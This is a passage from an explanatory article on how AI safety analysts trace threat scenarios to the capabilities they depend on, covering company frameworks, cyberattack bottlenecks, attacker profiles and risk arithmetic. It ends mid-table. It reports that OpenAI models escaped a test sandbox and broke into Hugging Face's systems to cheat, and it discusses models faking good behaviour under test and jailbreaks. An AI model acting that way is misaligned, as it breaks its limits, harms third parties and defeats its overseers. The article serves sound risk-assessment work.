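# Identifying the AI capability a threat scenario depends on, and measuring how far current systems are from it

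## What an enabling capability is, and why analysts look for one

An enabling capability is an ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must have for a particular threat scenario to succeed, and that the people behind the threat cannot easily get another way. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers look for these abilities because they can test a system for them before its public release. The practice took shape in 2023 around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The leading companies now use it to decide what protections a new model needs before release.

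In one scenario, a small criminal group wants to break into the networks of forty hospitals within a year and hold them to ransom. The hospitals are hardened targets, meaning that they have strong, current defences. The group has some money and can use ready-made hacking tools, rent servers and write a convincing fake email. But it lacks the rare skill needed to find a zero-day (a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed) and build an exploit (a working method of breaking in through the flaw). An AI system that did this part for the group would give it a workable plan.

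A threat model is an account of who might cause harm with an AI system, by what route and with what result. One example is criminals using AI to extort organisations through unknown software flaws (zero-days). A risk scenario is one concrete instance of a threat model, with a stated actor, target, time frame and outcome, as in the forty-hospital example. The enabling capability there is finding and exploiting zero-days without expert help. The plan may well require writing emails too, but that isn't an enabling capability because the group can already do it. Real scenarios take longer to work through because analysts have to lay out every step and ask what the actor lacks at each one.

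OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of rules for dangerous models, uses much the same reasoning. It notes that weaker flaws already sell cheaply, so a model that finds more of them would not relieve a real shortage. But exploits against hardened platforms are scarce, and a model that produced them would help attackers of many skill levels.

How much a model helps depends on who is using it. Uplift is how much better an actor performs with the AI than without it, and an intelligence agency with its own flaw-finders would get less of it from the same model than the criminal group would. Carter Musheno compares this to a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Every actor starts with some rungs in place (money, staff, equipment, expertise),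 AI adds others, and the harm becomes feasible once the ladder reaches a gate. On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment very well does not remove the constraint of obtaining centrifuges.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which analysts treat a model as able to enable the scenario. The gap is the distance between what current systems do and that threshold, measured in a named unit such as the share of test break-ins a model completes. The gap has closed for the ability in the hospital scenario, at least by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

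The hospital case is simpler than most because only one piece is missing. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early and influential paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) write that the riskiest scenarios will probably combine several such capabilities. They add that a user can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks, or hire people or other AI systems to supply it. A model can therefore be weak at something a plan requires and still be capable enough for the plan to work.

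### Why companies test for capability and not for risk

People ultimately care about risk, which is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Some industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined whether AI companies could set similar limits, and concluded that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on the estimates.

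In the hospital example, an analyst estimating the chance that forty hospitals go down would need to know how many groups want to try, how many of those could get the model, how fast hospitals repair flaws and how often the police intervene first. The outcome also depends partly on luck. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the existing information is split between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points.

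A company can determine on its own, before release, whether a model can build an exploit against a hardened system. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its rules. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra had reached that level. No one could have measured the yearly risk of a mass hospital attack in those three and a half weeks, and it may not be measurable at all.

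Analysts therefore use capability as a substitute for risk. Koessler and colleagues call it an "imperfect proxy" and place it between training compute and risk. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only loosely related to harm. The European Union's AI Act uses it as a first filter, presuming "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Risk itself is the right quantity to measure, but it is very hard to estimate.

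The proxy can overstate or understate risk. A model may pass a threshold but add little risk because the people who would misuse it have no access or because defenders have improved. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Understated risk is harder to notice. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model might later use newer models as tools, or that society might prove less resilient than expected. In either case, the risk would grow without changing the old test result.

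A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, with no common measure of harm, may also unknowingly accept far more risk in one field than in the other. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help set the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

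All this assumes that capability is much easier to measure, which experience since 2024 only partly supports. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, reviewed two and a half years of its own policy and reported that capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. Hacking is easier to test, because an exploit either works or does not. The argument for testing capability is strongest where success produces something a tester can check, and this is harder in biology, where much of what matters happens at a laboratory bench.

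### Capability, propensity and access

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Researchers call what a model tends to do its propensity, and Shevlane and colleagues asked for separate tests of capability and propensity. A model can have a dangerous capability without a harmful propensity, or the reverse. As CSIS notes, a model may be dangerous even while it does just what its user wants, because the user may be a criminal. A model that constantly breaks rules may be too weak for that to matter much.

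OpenAI's results from the summer of 2026 are an unusually clear case of hacking ability and the tendency to misuse it moving in opposite directions. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get material that would help them cheat. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that test and gave models the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. In the tests that simulated the original environment, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the forbidden systems 56% of the time. Astra, a later model that is much better at hacking, never did.

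Refusal is the more relevant propensity in the hospital scenario because the harmful intention comes from the user. When tested with a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions) seeking forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. Astra's rate is a large improvement, but refusing more often doesn't change the model's underlying skill, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak that works gets help from a stronger model than before.

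Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than a solved problem, because a model could fake good behaviour but not a working exploit. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model able to recognise a test could behave well for as long as the test lasts. This is one reason for their rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Treating the model as less dangerous then requires evidence about its propensities.

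Access, meaning who can use the model and what it can reach, is a separate matter. OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but it had planned to open advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers at first, and to more defenders later. The criminal group would have to get past that restriction or steal the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers both routes, asking developers to show that neither use of their products nor theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would make catastrophe significantly more likely.

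The model's own access to other systems matters too. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A system needs only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge to meet it. An organisation could therefore cause a model to meet the threshold by connecting it to more systems, without improving the model itself.

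### From lists of abilities to company thresholds

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, 21 authors in all, published a list of nine dangerous capabilities. They focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left out skills useful for nearly everything, such as browsing the internet. The list described kinds of ability without setting levels, so a developer could use it to decide what to test for but not what result should stop a release.

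Anthropic adopted a rule of that sort in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy used if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Anthropic later described the language models of that time as "essentially chat interfaces", and the policy dealt with dangers that did not yet exist. OpenAI followed in December with four categories of risk, each with four levels from low to critical. It would release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below.

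Google DeepMind published a similar framework in 2024. At a summit in South Korea that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Anthropic says the company policies informed later rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

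The lists became shorter as companies tied them to particular scenarios. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, down from four in the first, and sets out five conditions that a category must meet.

| List | Abilities or risk areas | How the authors chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Cyber-offence; deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy; weapons acquisition; long-horizon planning; AI development; situational awareness; self-proliferation | Mostly abilities useful for gaining influence, threatening security or evading human oversight |
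| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | The smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe the company could reasonably foresee |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | A plausible route to harm; measurable; severe; net new; immediate or impossible to remedy |

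Of OpenAI's conditions, "net new" is the closest to the idea of an enabling capability. It means that the actor could not cause the outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools available around 2021 and no advanced AI. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in the same revision and, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, chose to handle it by other means, including limits on the use of its products for political campaigning. Anthropic's current threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon is closer still to the idea of an enabling capability. A model meets it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to making such weapons.

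These documents are changing again now that models have reached levels that were hypothetical when the documents were written. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and the company acknowledged in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs an approach that goes beyond its current one. In November it proposed something different, industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities in general. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and one measure would be perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

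A general measure of capability makes sense if the worry is that people will lose the ability to oversee powerful systems at all. It is much less useful for judging the threat to the forty hospitals, because two models with the same perplexity could differ widely in how well they break into computers if only one was trained to do it.

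## Working back from a scenario to the capability it depends on

Analysts start with an outcome they want to prevent, write down how a particular actor would bring it about, and look for the steps that would fail without AI. They work from the attack because a general measure such as perplexity can't show which skill the hospital attackers lack.

One of the clearest accounts of the procedure comes from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI models. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, begin with the decision that a test will inform. They then choose threat models and risk scenarios, derive what they call critical capabilities, and set a threshold last. An industry body for AI developers fills in some of the middle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to write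 out the attacker's steps in order and to state what tools, skills and resources they assume the attacker has. An analyst who follows both works through six questions:

1. What decision depends on the answer? A company deciding whether to release a model may need different evidence from a regulator deciding who should have access to it.
2. Who is the actor?
3. What exactly happens in the scenario, to which target and by when?
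4. What steps lead to that outcome?
5. What does the actor already have at each step? Skill, money, equipment and access all count, and so does the ability to hire someone.
6. At which steps would AI turn failure into success, or one success into many?

The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do at the steps that remain after question six. In practice, analysts go back and forth between the questions. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to list every threat model in advance, and that people usually settle the risk and the capabilities together. They don't object to this, as long as the threshold is clear before anyone argues over a test result.

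### An attack from inside

In the Pattern Labs example, a decision maker, such as a regulator, is deciding whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The fear is that the system would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

The details of the decision narrow the problem considerably before anyone considers capabilities. The decision covers only the next year and the decision maker's own territory, so a state without nuclear plants can drop every nuclear scenario. Experts will read the results, so the tests needn't produce an automatic verdict. The decision maker cares only about insiders, meaning developers who attack the operator they work for.

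Gekker and colleagues then compare the skills the attack requires with those such a person already has. The developer programs for a living and has basic knowledge of the infrastructure. Outside reconnaissance (researching a target from public sources) is unnecessary, because an employee knows the place and would probably act from within its network. The missing skill is lateral movement, which means getting from a computer the attacker controls to more important computers on the same network while keeping the ability to run malicious code. A developer's job gives access to some machines but doesn't normally teach anyone how to break into the others.

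If the attacker worked somewhere else, outside reconnaissance and getting into the network would go back on the list. Programming would stay off it in both cases, so a set of tests made up mostly of programming tasks could show models improving year after year and still give the decision maker very little evidence about either attack.

Gekker and colleagues expect the capabilities worth testing to be of three kinds: those that remove a critical bottleneck for the actor, those that do the most challenging part of the work, and those that allow a large increase in scale. These kinds can overlap. For the group attacking forty hospitals, finding a zero-day is both the bottleneck and the hardest part. For an intelligence agency with its own specialists, finding one would still be hard, but it wouldn't be a bottleneck.

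Companies already build tests around bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists "bottleneck assessments" among the common types of test. These look for abilities that specialists believe would remove a bottleneck. Scale is easier to overlook because the skill involved can be ordinary. Many people can write one convincing fake email, but a model that writes a different one for each of 100,000 employees lets a small group attempt a much larger attack.

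Someone also has to decide where one capability ends and another begins. Finding software flaws could count as one capability or as a separate one for each type of flaw, and a model might be excellent at finding one type and poor at finding the rest. Gekker and colleagues advise choosing the definition that makes testing efficient and fits the decision.

### Google's minimal set

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), Google first traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause that harm. The set excludes skills that would help the attacker but that the plan doesn't require.

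Suppose the hospital attackers could succeed with a model that either finds an unknown flaw and builds an exploit for it, or impersonates hospital staff on the phone and then moves through the network unnoticed. The scenario becomes possible as soon as a model has both abilities on either path. To show that the scenario is still out of reach, a tester has to find at least one missing ability on each path. A low score on building exploits doesn't rule out the attack if the model can impersonate staff and move through the network unnoticed.

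Google relies on this reasoning when it decides what to release. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That conclusion follows only if Google has traced the path an attacker would take, and its rule covers the main foreseeable paths. Google also says that it keeps assessing whether there are other areas of risk and learns from what happens after release. Both practices help, although lessons learned after release may come too late to protect the first victims.

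The Google rule and the Pattern Labs categories can produce different lists because Google's rule includes only what is necessary, while Pattern Labs includes whatever would make a critical difference to the actor. Sending 100,000 tailored emails makes a large difference but isn't necessary for breaking into one hospital, so it belongs in a minimal set only if the scenario specifies a large number of victims. This is a good reason to specify the scale of harm in the scenario at the start. Otherwise an analyst can leave out the third kind of capability without noticing.

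### Looking for the expensive steps

Both approaches require knowing which steps hold attackers back. In the Pattern Labs example, this comes from reasoning about one imagined person. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to identify those steps from records of real attacks.

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and on records of past break-ins. From these it selects seven types of attack, favouring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The seven are phishing, malicious software such as ransomware, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, interception of messages between two parties, two kinds of attack on websites,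 and zero-day attacks.

Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and costs like that have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI is a steep fall in the cost of the steps that used to be expensive. They compare their method to measuring inflation, because it fixes a basket of typical attacks and then tracks what AI does to the cost of each part.

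To find the expensive stages of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each stage, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

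| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious software or other tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Gains a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
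| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, destroys or locks what the attack was for | 5 | 17.6% |

On average, attackers used more than half of their resources on weaponisation and reconnaissance, both of which happen before they break in. One case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, accounts for much of the final stage's figure, which falls to 11% without it.

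The thirteen attacks have 34 bottlenecks in total, an average of between two and three each. If a model took over only the stage that required the most resources, the attacker would often still face another demanding stage. In the large data breaches, such as those at Equifax and Marriott, the resources required were spread even more evenly across stages, so no single stage stands out as the one to monitor.

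These are careful guesses by a few people at one company, and for six of the attacks only one expert made the initial estimate. The more serious limitation is that the survey shows which stages take the most resources for a competent professional, and a stage that needs few resources from that person can still be impossible for someone less skilled. Exploitation took under a tenth of the resources on average, yet it is the stage the hospital group cannot get past.

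Rodriguez and colleagues then picked 50 security challenges from Pattern Labs' private collection to match the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model of the time, solved 11 of them. That score is now only of historical interest, but a comparison of the field's existing tests with the stages of an attack has more lasting value. It showed that much of the attention had gone to exploiting flaws and little to reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping a foothold. Working back from whole attacks can show gaps in a collection of tests that scores on those tests would not reveal.

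### The same attack by different people

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes every risk with three separate variables: the enabling capability, the deployment environment (where and under what constraints the model operates) and the threat source (whoever or whatever could set off the harm). Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these variables to seven areas of risk. It used specific combinations of the three to build threat scenarios, which are the basis of its "yellow lines".

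In these terms, Pattern Labs fixed the environment (a monitored infrastructure network) and the threat source (an employed developer), then worked out the capability the scenario depends on. The scheme also covers cases with no malicious person, because the threat source can be the model itself. Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face when they did so in July 2026, so an analyst who considered only criminals and spies would have had no scenario for it.

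In practice, deployment context and affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do) get less systematic attention than the third variable, capability, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). This is a weakness in any method that ends by naming a capability, because the danger can also grow with a model's access to other systems, as it does under Anthropic's sabotage threshold.

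The environment matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapts the scheme to these models. It describes four levels of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

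What an actor already has can depend on what more skilled actors publish. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which an ordinary user can then download without having any of the team's skill. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get from the model's weights through further training, even when the concern is about someone much less capable.

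They also add a fourth variable, societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Better defences raise the capability needed to cause harm, so the forty-hospital scenario requires a stronger model in a country where hospitals repair flaws within a day than in one where they take months.

How precisely an analyst describes the actor matters as much as how many variables the scheme has, because two companies can appear to test for the same danger while imagining quite different actors. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, a small developer, gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled"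 or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor.

Zhang proposes rating actors on six attributes: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each has four or five levels. The money scale, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, with boundaries based partly on what past terrorist plots and criminal operations cost.

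Two of Zhang's examples show why one overall rating of an attacker's capability isn't enough. Someone who rated both attackers "moderately capable" would probably give them the same test, but they need different ones. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher working alone, with training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, several months and almost no money. The second is a group of five criminals with more money, better technical skills and about a week, but little knowledge of their target. The researcher already has the knowledge that a chatbot could supply, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, using participants who have expertise. For the criminals, tests should check whether the model fills gaps in knowledge and speeds up research on the target.

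The levels are harder to apply consistently than to define. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, but assigns a level meant for people who run and control their own models. Zhang also describes the criminals' fluency as "intermediate" but rates them "advanced". A tester who worked from the descriptions would build an easier test than one who worked from the ratings.

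In the forty-hospital attack, the AI capability the scenario depends on can change greatly when the actor changes, even if the outcome, target and one-year limit stay the same.

| | Lone novice | Small criminal group | State intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying the hospitals | Needs help | Can do it | Can do it |
| Getting past strong defences | Can't do it | Can't do it | Can do it with its own specialists |
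| Spreading through a network | Can't do it | Can do it with existing tools | Can do it |
| Repeating the attack forty times | Can't do it | Can do it once it has exploits | Depends on how many specialists it can spare |
| **What the AI must be able to do** | Carry out nearly the whole attack | Find and exploit zero-days | Do the specialists' work on many targets at once |

A state with enough specialists could attack forty hospitals without AI, so for that state the scenario has no enabling capability. It would have one if the number of hospitals rose to 4,000. AI gives the agency what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift, an increase in the scale and speed of attacks rather than in skill.

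The novice needs the most help from the model. Any system that could carry out nearly the whole attack for a novice could also find the flaws the criminal group needs, but a weaker system might be enough for the group. A company that considered only novices when setting its threshold could therefore set it too high.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that company frameworks mostly address low-skilled actors. They generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded actors, such as state hacking units, even though these may be able to do the most harm. One argument for focusing on low-skilled actors is that they are far more numerous. Skilled actors may also gain less from AI at first, and the Forum thinks they may pay more attention to international norms. The Forum leaves open how to compare a small gain for each of many novices with a large gain for one capable actor.

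### When there is more than one route

Naming one capability for each actor assumes that the analyst knows which route the actor will take. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that most threat models need several capabilities or have several paths to harm. The group targeting hospitals might bribe an employee, buy a stolen password or wait for a hospital to fall behind on its software updates. If a new model makes one of those routes much easier, a test of zero-day discovery won't detect the change. The company could then accurately report that its model is far below the threshold, even though the model has made hospitals easier to attack.

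When a scenario can unfold by several routes, the usual approach is to map them and look for steps they share. Whether attackers get into a hospital network through a zero-day, a stolen password or a bribed employee, they will usually have to spread from one computer to others (lateral movement) before they can halt the hospital's operations. A test of lateral movement is therefore relevant to all three routes, and to the Pattern Labs insider. Weaponisation may be another shared step, since Rodriguez and colleagues found in their survey that it was a bottleneck in nine of thirteen quite different attacks.

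Shared steps reduce the number of things to test, but steps with the same label can require different skills. Preparing the tools for an attack on a power grid and preparing ransomware both count as weaponisation, and a model could be good at only one of them. Testing a shared step also gives no useful warning if the actor can already do it. The hospital group has ready-made tools for spreading through a network, so a model that is bad at lateral movement wouldn't stop them. For that group, the analyst has to test each way of getting into the network separately.

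Routes that nobody has listed are a harder problem. Zhang points out that the standard ways of breaking an attack into stages come from observing what attackers have already done. AI could make practical the routes that people avoided because they required too much tedious work. The attempts in the DeepMind collection have a similar bias, since people made them with the AI systems they had at the time.

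Few companies would claim that their list of threat scenarios is complete, but they can keep adding to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for having no procedure to look for new kinds of risk, or new versions of familiar ones, before release. Its example is a model that can take in much more text at once and so learns unfamiliar tasks better from its instructions. This might open a new route to a familiar harm, which a company could miss if it only repeated its old tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating threat models with each new incident and test result.

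Even with regular updates, the analyst learns more when a model succeeds than when it fails. If the model can supply everything the actor lacks on one realistic route, the scenario is feasible for that actor, but a failure rules out only that route. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, went further in February 2026, telling Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That seems too strong for a case as narrow as the Pattern Labs insider, which has fairly few routes to check because it covers one kind of attacker, one territory and one year. The claim is much more plausible for a company trying to rule out every serious cyberattack by anyone who might use its model.

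## Estimating how much a capability changes the risk

Listing the routes to harm shows where an attacker might use AI, but not how much worse things would get if the attacker had it. Analysts estimate this from how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. The simplest method multiplies the three:

*Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success*

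Expected harm is a long-run average, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million is an expected harm of $1 million. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use expected harm to compare AI companies' thresholds for misuse. They calculate it for each route of attack, with and without AI. The difference is the marginal risk, or the expected harm that AI adds.

### A five-step attack

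Suppose criminals attack hospitals one at a time, and each attack has five steps with the made-up success rates below. Each rate applies to attackers who have completed all the earlier steps.

| Step | Chance of success | Largest possible gain from perfecting this step alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Study the hospital | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 2. Prepare tools and servers | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 3. Find and exploit an unknown flaw | 0.05 | 20 times |
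| 4. Spread through the network | 0.7 | 1.4 times |
| 5. Disable enough to force a payment | 0.6 | 1.7 times |

Multiplying the five rates gives an overall chance of about 1.5%, or one success in 66 attempts. An AI model that raised the third rate from 0.05 to 0.5 would raise the overall chance to 15%, ten times as high. A model that made the second step certain to succeed would raise it only to 1.9%, an increase of a quarter. The second model might look better if the two were compared only on their success rates, because it never fails at its task while the first fails half the time.

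At 0.5, the third step is still slightly the weakest, but perfecting it would now only double the attackers' chances. If a later model raised it to 0.9, the overall chance of success would be 27% and the last step would be the weakest. Further progress in finding flaws could then raise that chance by at most a ninth, while perfecting the last step would raise it by two thirds. A company that still tested only for flaw-finding would be tracking an ability whose further improvement made little difference to the attack.

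AI can also raise the number of attempts. If the criminals make 100 attempts a year and each success costs $2 million, the expected harm is about $3 million a year. The model that is good at exploits raises this to $30 million, and so does a model that adds no skill but does enough of the routine work for the group to make 1,000 attempts. To expect forty successes, the group would need about 2,650 attempts at the original success rates, or 265 with the improved third step.

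More attempts raise the chance of success less when they would all fail for the same reason. An exploit that fails at one hospital will probably fail at another that runs the same software, so the second attempt adds little.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the success rates of each step gives the correct overall probability if each rate is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Analysts often have only an average rate for each step, and multiplying averages treats the steps as independent, which can make the estimate badly wrong.

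Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps can underestimate its chance of success when some targets are weaker at every step. Suppose an attack on hospitals has two steps. Each step works 90% of the time in the half of hospitals that are badly run and 10% of the time in the half that are well run. Each step therefore works 50% of the time on average, and multiplying gives 25%. But the attack succeeds against 81% of the first group and 1% of the second, or 41% overall. Attackers who get through the first step are probably in a badly run hospital, so their chance at the second step is 82%, not 50%.

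Dependence can also lower the total, for example when a noisy break-in alerts the security staff and makes every later step harder.

AI creates a dependence of its own between steps, because one model may help at several of them, and a model that is good at building exploits is probably also good at moving through a network. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Part of the reason is that modeling dependence takes more work, since five quantities have ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlations between stages and don't adjust the chance of success at each stage for the attacker's skill.

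### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the things that affect an outcome, with a table of probabilities for each one. Each is a node with a few possible states, such as an email filter that blocks a message or lets it through. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second, and the second node's table gives its probabilities for each state of the first. These tables include the dependence that a single product of probabilities leaves out.

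Several of the same researchers had already proposed such networks for setting limits on AI risk. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start with a threshold that is too vague to calculate, which is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope or dramatically changes the threat landscape. They divide it into parts, including exploit development, stolen credentials and social engineering (tricking people), and break social engineering down further, as far as phishing emails.

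Jackson and colleagues' phishing nodes include how well the AI writes, how believable the email is, who the attacker is and how often defences detect the message. The arrows lead to a final node, whether an employee opens a malicious email. The researchers then collect evidence for the nodes. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, for example, 54% of people clicked links in fully automated AI phishing emails, about the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for traditional phishing emails. In the same work, an AI model used as a detector caught 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

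They draw the network but don't calculate a result from it. A smaller version shows how the calculation would work, using the two click rates from the experiment and made-up values for the other numbers.

| | Crude email | Convincing email |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all phishing emails | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that the filter lets it through | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that the employee clicks if it arrives | 12% | 54% |

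Of all the emails sent, 0.8% are crude ones that get through the filter and are clicked, and 6.5% are convincing ones that get through and are clicked, so the attacker succeeds with about 7.3% of emails. If new evidence shows that AI has raised the share of convincing emails to 90%, the success rate rises to 19.6%. If the hospital then installs a better filter that lets through only 3% of convincing emails, the success rate falls to 1.6%, well below the original 7.3%, even though the attackers' AI is as good as before.

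An analyst can also use the original table to reason from an outcome to its likely cause. Learning only that an employee clicked raises the probability that the email was convincing from 30% to 89%. An investigator could use the same reasoning after an attack to judge which ability most likely made the difference.

Networks have limitations too. A node that depends on five others with four states each needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain a loop, so it can represent one improvement in the filter but not attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. The evidence used in a network may be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports, a major source of phishing figures, may overstate the threat to increase demand for security products.

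### From a test score to a probability

Both methods need someone to judge what a test result means for a real attack. A model that solves half the puzzles in a hacking test doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of completing a step in an attack on a real company. Researchers usually ask experts to estimate that chance, just as nuclear regulators ask experts to estimate the probability of accidents that are too rare to calculate from past records.

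One of the first attempts to do this for AI came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about a single step in an attack on a large company, creating and deploying malware. An earlier panel of professional forecasters had estimated that a criminal group had a 25% chance of doing this without AI.

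The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges that records how long the fastest human team took on each. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from an AI that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it for five minutes in one of two discussion groups, and then made a final estimate.

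| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve, by fastest human time | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|
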